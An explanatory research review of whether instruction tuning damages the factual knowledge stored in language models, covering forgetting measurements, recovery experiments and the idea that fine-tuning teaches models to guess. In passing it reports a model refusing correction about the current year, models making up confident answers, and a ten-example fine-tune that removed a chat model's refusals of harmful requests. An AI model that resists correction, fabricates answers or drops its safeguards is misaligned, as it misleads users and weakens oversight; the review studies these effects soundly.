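# Interference between instruction-following and factual knowledge in language models trained as a single network

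## What would it mean for instruction-following and factual knowledge to interfere?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces the base model. The network processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The network learns many facts as a by-product, because they help it predict text. For example, it can better predict what follows "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" if its weights encode the answer. Facts that a model can produce without finding them in the prompt are usually called parametric knowledge.

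A base model continues text, so when given a question it may add four more questions instead of answering. Post-training, the second stage, turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. This is called instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions and the aim is a model that does what users ask. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts that post-training began as a way to improve instruction-following and has since also been used to shape truthfulness, the refusal of harmful requests and the confidence of the model's output.

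Nothing in this recipe reserves separate parts of the network for facts and for following instructions. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the error on the current examples, then updates all the weights. The second stage starts with the weights from the first, and plain fine-tuning changes all of them, though developers can instead freeze some or confine the changes to a small add-on. Fine-tuning may therefore cause interference, which is a loss in one ability caused by training another in the same weights.

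"Interference" can also mean a conflict that arises within a single prompt. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Venkateswaran and colleagues gave models multiple-choice knowledge questions with simple instructions attached, such as changing the case of the answer, and found that even instructions with no bearing on the answer hurt the models' performance. The weights stay fixed in that case, whereas with interference from training, the loss is already in the weights before anyone types a prompt.

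### Where the facts sit

Whether two abilities collide depends partly on where the network keeps them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of component. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and they hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that a feed-forward layer behaves much like a lookup table with soft matching. Leaving out minor terms, its output is

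FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, each row of K is a "key", each row of V is the matching "value", and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, turns negative numbers into zero. The layer compares x with every key and adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. To see what the keys respond to, they sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and gave human annotators the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key: text about television shows, say, or phrases that end in a time range.

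A later experiment tied particular facts to these layers. Meng and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), scrambled the model's internal representation of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower until the answer "Paris" became unlikely, then restored the original activity one component at a time to see which components brought the answer back. Restoring a small number of feed-forward modules in the middle layers produced most of the recovery. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the steps of recall. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early feed-forward layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the representation of the last token of its name. Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the end of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then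 extract the matching attribute, "Apple".

The division between feed-forward layers that store facts and attention layers that retrieve them is only approximate. The same 2023 experiments found that the attention heads that retrieve facts often hold subject-to-attribute mappings of their own. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the restoration experiment across several model families. It found the expected pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward ones. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) searched for a set of layers that was enough to retrieve a fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue being German, but would fail if any one layer were removed. Facts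 generally needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved by a second, deeper set. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), calls the division of labour "not exclusive", which seems right. Protecting the feed-forward layers would therefore not protect every fact, and a loss found in one model family may not occur in another.

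Instruction tuning apparently does not move facts much within the network. Du and colleagues took pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", copied internal activity from the true one into the false one, and mapped where the copy flipped the model's true-or-false answer. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the maps for the base and post-trained models correlated at between 0.979 and 0.998, depending on the dataset. Because both models seem to read facts from the same places, interference is possible, but the maps don't show that it happens. They would look much the same whether or not tuning had weakened some individual facts.

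### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old associations when they learn new ones, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen, and Roger Ratcliff shortly afterwards, attributed the loss to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise. French suggested that the damage comes largely from overlap between the internal representations of old and new items, so reducing the overlap should reduce the damage. The early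 networks were tiny and learned arbitrary patterns to the exclusion of everything else, and later work found much milder effects in networks that had first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain. The 1989 result shows that shared weights can cause drastic loss, but how much they cause in a large pre-trained model has to be measured.

### Three things "worse at facts" can mean

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). If a base model answers correctly and its instruction-tuned successor does not, researchers would count this change in answers as forgetting, but at least three different things could have caused it.

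The tuning may have erased the fact. In that case no prompt brings it back, the model does no better than chance at picking Oasis from a list, and teaching it the fact again takes about as long as teaching a model that never had it.

Interference may also cause an access failure, in which the fact is still in the weights but the model no longer recalls it when asked the usual question. For example, the model might complete "Oasis played their first gig at the" correctly but fail when given the venue and asked which band played its first gig there.

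The third possibility is that the model's policy on when to answer has changed. The model still has the fact but replies that it is not sure, and it answers Oasis if the prompt requires a best guess. The policy can also shift the opposite way, so that a model that used to decline obscure questions now attempts all of them and makes more errors, although it has lost no knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues offer a test for distinguishing erasure from access failure. They give the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If more than half of its gradable responses are right on either task, the fact counts as encoded. The fact counts as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four plain questions, two in each direction. Among 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 (both since superseded)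 encoded 95–98%, but without written-out reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The study did not compare a model before and after tuning, so it cannot show what tuning did, but it does show that a wrong answer is poor evidence of a missing fact. A fact that fails the encoding test may also still be stored in the weights, even though neither prompt retrieves it.

Researchers with access to the weights have further ways to test whether a missing fact was erased or only hidden. An older method is to time how quickly the network relearns it. French reports that networks that seem to have lost everything often recover it very quickly, though later studies found cases of greater loss. A newer method is to undo part of the training. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, on new facts until its recall of old ones dropped.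 They then subtracted a single direction of change from each weight matrix, and most of the lost recall returned. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. A fact that returns without retraining was hidden, and psychologists have similarly distinguished stored from accessible memories since at least the 1960s. Some of the lost recall did not return, so the experiment found both kinds of loss.

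Training can change a model's policy more easily than one might expect. A forum post, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, describes training a model on facts from 2025 together with the claim that its knowledge ends in 2024. Under certain prompts, the model then refused more often and cited the cutoff, although it had been trained on the facts. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on prompts containing a terse false claim that contradicted a stored fact. In the Gemma family, the number of prompts on which the model gave neither the stored answer nor the false one rose from 0 to 48 after tuning. If a benchmark marked every such response as wrong, the lower score would look like a loss of knowledge.

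### What would count as evidence

The inquiry starts with a drop in factual accuracy after instruction tuning. Three further results would help attribute that drop to shared weights, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable template for each.

One way to test for interference is to compare the model with a matched model trained on only one of the two goals. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 8,000 questions whose answers the model already knew mixed with 8,000 whose answers it did not, and trained a control on the known questions alone. Both models learn the question-and-answer format, but only the first has to learn new facts. If only the first model loses old facts, the new facts caused the loss, not the format. In reports of "fine-tuning damage", it is easy to confuse this interference between new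 and old facts with interference between facts and instruction-following. A full test of the second kind needs a model trained to follow instructions on data with no new facts and, to measure damage to instruction-following, a model that learns new facts without further practice at instructions.

The loss should also grow with overlap. Kaplan and colleagues varied the names in their invented facts. Some resembled real places ("Bergadena"), which the network represents much as it represents real cities, and others were arbitrary codes ("Loc_fcfb42"). If new training disturbs old facts through shared representations, the lifelike names should do more harm at the same number of facts. If the network were simply running out of room, the number of facts should matter and the names should not. (An associative-memory model makes the role of overlap exact.)

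Finally, the loss should shrink when the two abilities use separate storage. The closest test in the same experiments is a run that updated only the attention layers. The model learned the task and kept nearly all the old facts, but it learned only about 1% of the new ones. This is weak evidence that separation helps, because limiting the updates prevented most of the new factual learning as well as the sharing. In a convincing test, both abilities would reach full strength while using separate storage.

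### Rival explanations

Several other things change when a developer tunes a model, and any of them could produce the same drop.

The most obvious other explanation is the content of the training data. If the examples always supply an answer, even when the model had no way of knowing it, the model learns to answer regardless. A model with entirely separate storage for facts would pick up the same habit. Kaplan and colleagues call this explanation the behavioural account. It predicts similar damage whatever the new names look like, so the test with invented names also bears on it.

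The order of training also matters. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned the ones and then the twos, with no return to the ones. French describes a parallel in rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When switched back to 40, they relearned it no faster than they had learned the 8, whereas rats that had learned both intervals together could move between them quickly. The effect of order depends partly on shared weights, because learning one skill could not overwrite another if each had its own weights. But if mixing the two kinds of training removes the loss, shared weights alone did not cause it.

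The format of a test can make a model appear to have lost knowledge it still has. Base models do best when they complete a sentence, and tuned models do best when they answer a question, so a comparison that uses one prompt for both will tend to favour one of them. Calderon and colleagues included both forms in their encoding test because a tuned model may continue a sentence sensibly without mentioning the fact.

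Finally, rewards can teach a model to guess without damaging its memory. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" earns, so training pushes the model to guess however little it knows. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is one half when c is 1. A larger c would therefore produce a more cautious model from the same starting weights and the same facts.

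### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that training a model to follow instructions damages its factual knowledge, and training it on facts damages its instruction-following, because the same weights hold both. This damage would also explain two faults of tuned models. The first is overconfidence, meaning that the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. Researchers measure the gap between the two with metrics such as expected calibration error. The second is resistance to correction, meaning that the model keeps its answer even when the prompt contains good evidence against it.

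Tuning could cause overconfidence by weakening a model's factual knowledge while preserving or even strengthening its tendency to answer in a fluent and definite tone. But overconfidence could also arise without any loss of facts. The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* attributes part of the problem to the mismatch between the text a model learns from and the text it generates by sampling.

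A well-known anecdote about resistance to correction dates from November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and the model kept answering that the year was 2024. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* reports that news articles, images and search screenshots did not change its answer. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accepted the correct year once it had access to live information. One conversation, with no base model for comparison, is not enough to determine the cause of this resistance.

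Damage to stored facts explains resistance to the prompt less easily than it explains overconfidence. If tuning weakens a stored fact, we would expect the model to follow the prompt more often, because the stored fact has less influence on the answer. The hypothesis therefore needs an extra premise. Perhaps tuning replaces the fact with a wrong answer that is just as firmly stored, or perhaps it disturbs whatever part of the network weighs stored answers against the prompt. In the second case, the facts themselves could be intact.

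## Does instruction tuning erase facts the model already knew?

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that models they had trained on human judgements of the models' answers lost some of their general abilities. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the fall in a model's average score over a set of general benchmarks. The benchmarks cover reasoning, code and mathematics as well as knowledge, so the average can fall even if the model has lost no facts.

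How far general scores fall also depends on the training examples. Kim and colleagues took pairs of preferred and rejected answers, grouped them by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two, and trained on each group separately. General scores fell by 0.08 points with pairs where the model had barely favoured either answer, and by 0.84 points with a group where it had favoured one more strongly. Training on either group raised agreement with human preferences by 3.33 points.

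Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly found losses from fine-tuning too, but of different sizes. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results with drops ranging from about 2% to about 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The larger figure came from models with at most 7 billion weights that learned one task after another, which is not how developers usually build an assistant.

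Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, on the same base models. They had each tuned model write a response, then checked at each token whether the base model would have chosen the same one given the preceding text. The LoRA models' choices differed from the base model's mainly in the first few tokens of each sentence, while the fully tuned models' choices differed throughout. The LoRA models also gave more factually correct answers, and one tuned on 1,000 examples beat a fully tuned model trained on 326,000. When the fully tuned models made things up, the wrong words had often appeared in training examples on a similar topic.

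Interference would produce that pattern, but LoRA also limits how much a model learns from its training data, including any new facts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether LoRA protected old facts or kept the model from learning new ones.

Earlier studies mostly compared total scores. Later researchers began to count individual answers and to test whether the missing answers were still in the weights.

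### Counting answers one at a time

A total score can hide a good deal of forgetting. If a model forgets one US president and learns another, its score stays the same, but a user may need the fact it forgot. Harmon and colleagues therefore graded the answer to every question before and after training. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks, which they split into nearly 100 sub-tests.

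For a test of N questions, let a be 1 when the model answers a question correctly and 0 when it does not. Forgetting is the share of questions that go from right to wrong:

F = (1/N) × (number of questions with a = 1 before and a = 0 after)

The share of answers that go from wrong to right is called backward transfer. Subtracting the share that go from right to wrong gives the change in the total score.

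Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, so some right answers are lucky. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. It should then make one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy A has a lucky share of (1 − A)/(k − 1). They estimate the forgetting that luck alone would produce by multiplying this share by the error rate after training, and subtract it:

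F_chance = (1 − A_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − A_after)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and no question improves. Raw forgetting is then 10 points. The lucky share before training was 20/3, or 6.7 points, and 30% of that is 2 points, so F_true is 8 points. (The paper's own text gives about 6 for this case, which does not follow from the formula.)

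The correction is probably too small. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 80% knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses at the other 26.7%. If training leaves its knowledge untouched and it guesses afresh on the second test, it will be right the first time and wrong the second on 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 5%, of the questions. The formula subtracts only 6.7% × 20%, or 1.3%, which leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting where there was none. It subtracts too little because it uses the error rate over all questions, whereas lucky guesses occur only on questions the model does not know, where errors are much more common.

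Real models guess less randomly than this. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, showed 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 points of gain compared with the model it was trained from. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training barely changed the model, so a point or more of each figure below is likely to be noise.

Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning. It was highest in the categories they named culture and knowledge, while mathematics showed large gains. The table gives corrected figures, in percentage points, for two of the nine models in this part of the study.

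| Category | Qwen2.5 32B: lost | Qwen2.5 32B: gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 15.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.3 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics | 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Total | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

By this measure, the Llama model lost about a fifth of what it had truly known, and the Qwen model lost a little under a tenth. Both gained slightly more than they lost, so a comparison of total scores would have shown no damage. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, forgetting decreased with model size, from 8.5 points at 3 billion parameters to 6.7 at 32 billion.

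The peaks are weaker evidence against instruction tuning than they seem, given what the categories contain. "Culture" consists of two tasks, sports and film recommendation. "Knowledge" combines two MMLU subjects with tests of object counting and reading comprehension. Most of the textbook facts, from history and geography to medicine and physics, are under liberal arts and science. In those two categories, the losses were 4 to 8 points, and the gains were about as large or larger. So it is doubtful that tuning is especially damaging to factual knowledge.

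The gains in mathematics are open to a similar doubt. Base models received a few worked examples to teach them the answer format, while tuned models received only an instruction. On MMLU, the base models also had to answer immediately, while the tuned models could reason in writing first, which would by itself help with mathematics.

The format of a prompt or an answer can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge. A Qwen model with extra training on code would answer a question about the US president and then write code, which made the answer hard for the grading program to find. The model appeared to have forgotten much more when it received the same bare prompt as an instruction-tuned model than when the prompt included examples. Some models trained to reason about code gave a number when a multiple-choice test required a letter.

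Across the study's training recipes, forgetting ranged from 1.3 points for INTELLECT-2 to 28.8 for a Llama model trained heavily on mathematics. Each model keeps its facts and skills in one set of weights, so sharing weights cannot by itself explain this twentyfold difference. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained it, though broad training data seemed to cause less forgetting than narrow data.

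*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on models with up to 80 billion weights. Robustness and default behaviour changed markedly, as well as factual knowledge. Instruction tuning changed the models most. Training on preferences changed them less and partly restored lost abilities, so at least some of those abilities had probably not been erased.

### Are the missing answers still in the weights?

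The most direct test is to turn the tuned model back into something like a base model and see whether the answers return. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models on instruction data for ten epochs, or passes through the data. At each stage they briefly trained a copy on ordinary web text. To avoid teaching it new facts, they chose passages that the model already predicted well and had therefore probably seen in pre-training.

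Copies from the early epochs recovered fully on MMLU and on ARC, a science exam, and some did better than the original base model. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call this pseudo forgetting, meaning that the model had moved away from the patterns of plain text but still had the knowledge. Copies from the late epochs became just as good at predicting web text again, but their exam scores stayed clearly below the base model's. They call this remaining loss actual forgetting. Ten epochs is a lot (Ghosh and colleagues used three), so the permanent loss may be mainly due to overtraining. The model may also have relearned a few facts from the web text, which would make the early recovery look better than it was.

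Nobody knows exactly which facts real models were trained on, so Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used invented facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who were not in the biographies. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

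Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the damaged model on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested it on the other half. The training half did not contain the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost those facts could not have relearned them this way. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when the model had been trained on the new people for 150 steps, and to 96% when that training was complete. Almost all of the drop therefore came from a failure to access facts the model still stored, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

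Trained behaviour can also disappear and then return after a little more training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the share back to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly reteach everything from the original safety training, so most of it must have survived.

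The initial damage in the biography model came mostly from changes to its lower layers, including the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers. Freezing the lower layers raised accuracy on the earlier task from 11% to 44%, while the best other method that didn't rehearse old data reached 22%. This suggests that protecting certain weights from new training helps. But 44% is far below the level of retained knowledge found by the recovery test, so freezing prevented only part of the access failure.

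Palit and colleagues restored old facts in the small OLMo model by undoing one direction of the weight changes. They also studied when hidden facts return without any repair. Their main experiment again uses fictitious biographies. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the list of cities, in half. They trained a small transformer on biographies of 2,000 people whose answers came from the first half (group A) and 2,000 whose answers came from the second (group B). They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people without showing it the original 4,000 again.

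When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from the second half, recall of group A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later began a slow decline. Recall of group B, whose answers overlapped with the new ones, barely changed during the collapse.

At the lowest point, the model recalled 12% of group A's facts, but for 86% of group A's facts the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. For example, if a person's city was Boston and Boston was in the first half, the model still ranked Boston above every other first-half city, but now ranked some second-half city higher. The new examples had first taught the model a general rule, that answers come from the second half, and the model applied it to everyone whose facts it recalled in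 a similar way.

The old facts reappear as a side effect of learning the new ones. Transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale the network's internal activity to a fixed size, so a strong general push leaves less room for what is specific to each person. This doesn't hurt the model's performance on the new people while it knows nothing specific about them. Once it starts to learn their individual facts, the push interferes with those too, and further training reduces it. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the low point for the old facts moved between steps 34 and 100, but it always came when the model had learned 36–44% of the new facts.

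The results were less tidy in real language models. OLMo 2 1B started with 87% accuracy on 422 old facts. After 80 steps of training on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, its accuracy on the old facts had fallen to 28%. Removing the dominant direction of change from each weight matrix raised it to 77%. By step 400, accuracy had risen to 38% without the removal, and the same removal raised it to 70%.

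In a second run, the new facts were real products and their makers. The old facts never came back unaided, and recall was 55% after 400 steps. According to Palit and colleagues, this is because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of maker, so a general push stays useful and training never reduces it. Removing the dominant direction still raised recall to 79%. Most of the loss was reversible in both runs, but recall remained 8 to 17 points below the original 87%, and the facts that did not return may have been erased.

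In the run on products, the repair cut accuracy on the new facts from 100% to 66%. It was still better than stopping training early. At 34% accuracy on the new facts, the repaired model recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for an unrepaired model at the same stage.

All this concerns one small language model learning new facts, with answers chosen to differ from the old ones. Instruction data is different, but its examples all share a format. If they all push the model away from plain text, that would fit the early, reversible stage that Zhang, Cao and colleagues saw in Llama 2, though neither group tested the connection.

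### Does reinforcement learning improve recall?

If models still store many of the answers they fail to give, training might also make those answers easier to retrieve. The simplest evidence involves no training. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and reports that reasoning brought out answers to simple, one-step factual questions that the models otherwise had practically no chance of producing. Some of the benefit came from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content. The rest came from writing down related facts, which made the answer easier to retrieve.

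A model that answers correctly after reasoning may have inferred the answer rather than recalled it. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model could infer that Oasis probably played at the Boardwalk from the facts that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a club there, hosted new bands. However, they conclude that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

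Reinforcement learning seems to teach models to search their memory step by step. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pairs of published models, each made up of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same family. One benchmark tested whether models knew the meaning of medical codes such as 57.95, which stands for the replacement of a urinary catheter. Instruction-tuned models tended to answer directly and get it wrong, whereas reasoning models first recalled the relevant chapter, then the range of codes, then the procedure. On these questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and its instruction-tuned counterpart DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%.

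Prompting both models to go through the hierarchy step by step closed most of that gap, raising DeepSeek-V3 to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 to 79.2%. The prompt does not contain the answer, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have stored much of the information. But the questions are multiple choice, and knowing the right chapter may be enough to rule out the wrong options. This objection applies less to PopQA, where models must produce the answer themselves, but the gains there were smaller. The largest gap on PopQA with direct questions was 13.4 points.

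The comparison on medical codes includes the base model for one family, Qwen2.5 32B. When asked directly, the base model scored 22.1%, about what guessing among four options would give, while the instruction-tuned version scored 37.9% and the reasoning version 48.2%. With the step-by-step prompt, the three scored 40.4%, 46.9% and 50.5%. The gap between the base and reasoning models shrank from 26.1 to 10.1 points, so more than half of it was due to how the question was asked. These results show no sign that either kind of tuning destroyed the model's knowledge of the codes.

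The reasoning models sometimes did worse. On a test of finding the nearest common category of two patent codes, DeepSeek-V3 recalled short paths through the hierarchy more accurately than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead only on longer paths. The margins are rough because there were only 20 questions at each length.

Published model pairs differ in more than reinforcement learning, so Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They searched a large body of text for question-and-answer pairs and selected two groups that Qwen3-8B-Instruct got wrong in all three attempts. The first group covered facts the model had probably never seen, because the subject and answer never appeared together in the text. The second covered facts it had probably seen, because the subject and answer often appeared together. The researchers trained the model only on the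 first group and tested it on the second, which also asked about different kinds of relation.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test group from zero to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to only 0.96%. The training data contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have improved by making better use of what it had already stored. Luck on a fourth attempt cannot explain the gain from reinforcement learning, because the model with supervised fine-tuning had the same opportunity.

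Continuing to learn from its own recent attempts helped the model most. It recalled 2.4% of the test facts after training on correct answers it had generated once, at the start, and 9.6% when it generated new ones throughout training. The second result was nearly as high as with full reinforcement learning, which also penalises below-average attempts. The model still could not recall about 90% of the test facts. Either it had never stored them, despite their frequency in the text, or this training did not teach it to find them.

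*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that recall is a separate skill. Four reasoning models reasoned better about trivia questions when the prompt told them to think step by step, but they did not need that instruction for mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers then improved their recall.

### The limits of comparing published models

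Comparing a base model with its published assistant is not a controlled experiment, because developers rarely disclose everything they did in between. A model's label can also mislead. Harmon and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct out of the instruction-tuning group after discovering that it had gone through reinforcement learning. An assistant may also have seen more or newer text than its base model. It could then answer a question correctly because it learned the fact from that text, or be marked wrong because the answer key is outdated.

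No prompt format is perfect for comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned assistant. The base model may need examples in the prompt to answer at all, but people use the assistant without them. Harmon and colleagues left tests of truthfulness and safety out of their comparisons with base models because the examples would bias the behaviour being tested.

Researchers who do the tuning themselves avoid many of these difficulties. Ghosh and colleagues, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues, knew that their tuned models differed from the base only in the training they had applied. But both groups used data sets such as Alpaca, which contains 52,000 instructions with responses written by a stronger OpenAI model. Those responses presumably include facts that a small Llama 2 model did not know, so neither group can separate the effect of new facts from the effect of learning to follow instructions.

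## Does training on answers a model does not know teach it to guess?

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that a small model trained on a stronger model's answers, as Alpaca was, would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more often. According to The Decoder, Schulman described a base model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns the graph into answers. If the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model only learns to give the answer it has. But if the data include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph does not contain "Solo", training still pushes the model to answer, so it learns to give answers even when the facts are missing from its graph.

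This is the behavioural hypothesis. Checking the data for errors would not help, because both training answers are correct. The effect depends on whether this model already knows the answers, and the people who write the data usually cannot tell.

Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in a 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Suppose people write a text x after learning some fact h that the model cannot see. A model that imitates them as well as it can must produce x with probability

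P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h, and P(h) is how likely the model considers each one. Drawing a text from this distribution is the same as guessing a value for h and then writing as though the guess were an observation. The model will sound as sure as the people it imitates, who really did know h. The reverse can happen too, when a model that knows more than its teachers learns to act as if it knew less.

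Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and described two possible results of training a model on an answer it does not know. The model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm but little good, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, because it scores answers the model generates itself, and made-up answers will usually score badly.

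Some readers of the post were unconvinced. One asked why the argument should hold when fine-tuning updates all the weights, since training could then add "Solo" to the graph just as pre-training would have. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's own 2022 results, models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both base models and models further trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. But a base model and its tuned successor differ in many ways, so a test of the hypothesis has to keep the training the same and change only how many of the answers the model already knows.

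### Sorting facts by what the model can recall

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and questions generated from a database of facts about people, places, companies and books. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen examples of similar questions with answers. For each prompt they recorded one answer produced by always taking the most probable token, and 16 more sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each question into one of four levels of knowledge.

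| Level | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The top answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | The top answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
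| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems reliable. No matter what data the model was trained on, it later answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained for up to 50 epochs, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. None of the test questions appeared in the training sets, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pre-training.

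The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to then, deleting the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. They lowered accuracy later, as the model learned them. After 50 epochs, a model trained on a mixed set did worse than one trained on only the known part of that set, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Models trained on only the known part barely declined between the peak and epoch 50, so long training alone did not cause the drop.

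A linear formula fits the results from all the training sets and epochs well (R² = 0.86). With accuracy in percentage points,

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training examples)

When the model learns a further tenth of its training set, accuracy rises by about 0.7 points if it already knew those facts and falls by about 0.8 if it did not. The effect also carried over to seven kinds of question absent from training, although the coefficients were less than half as large. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers not based on what it knows.

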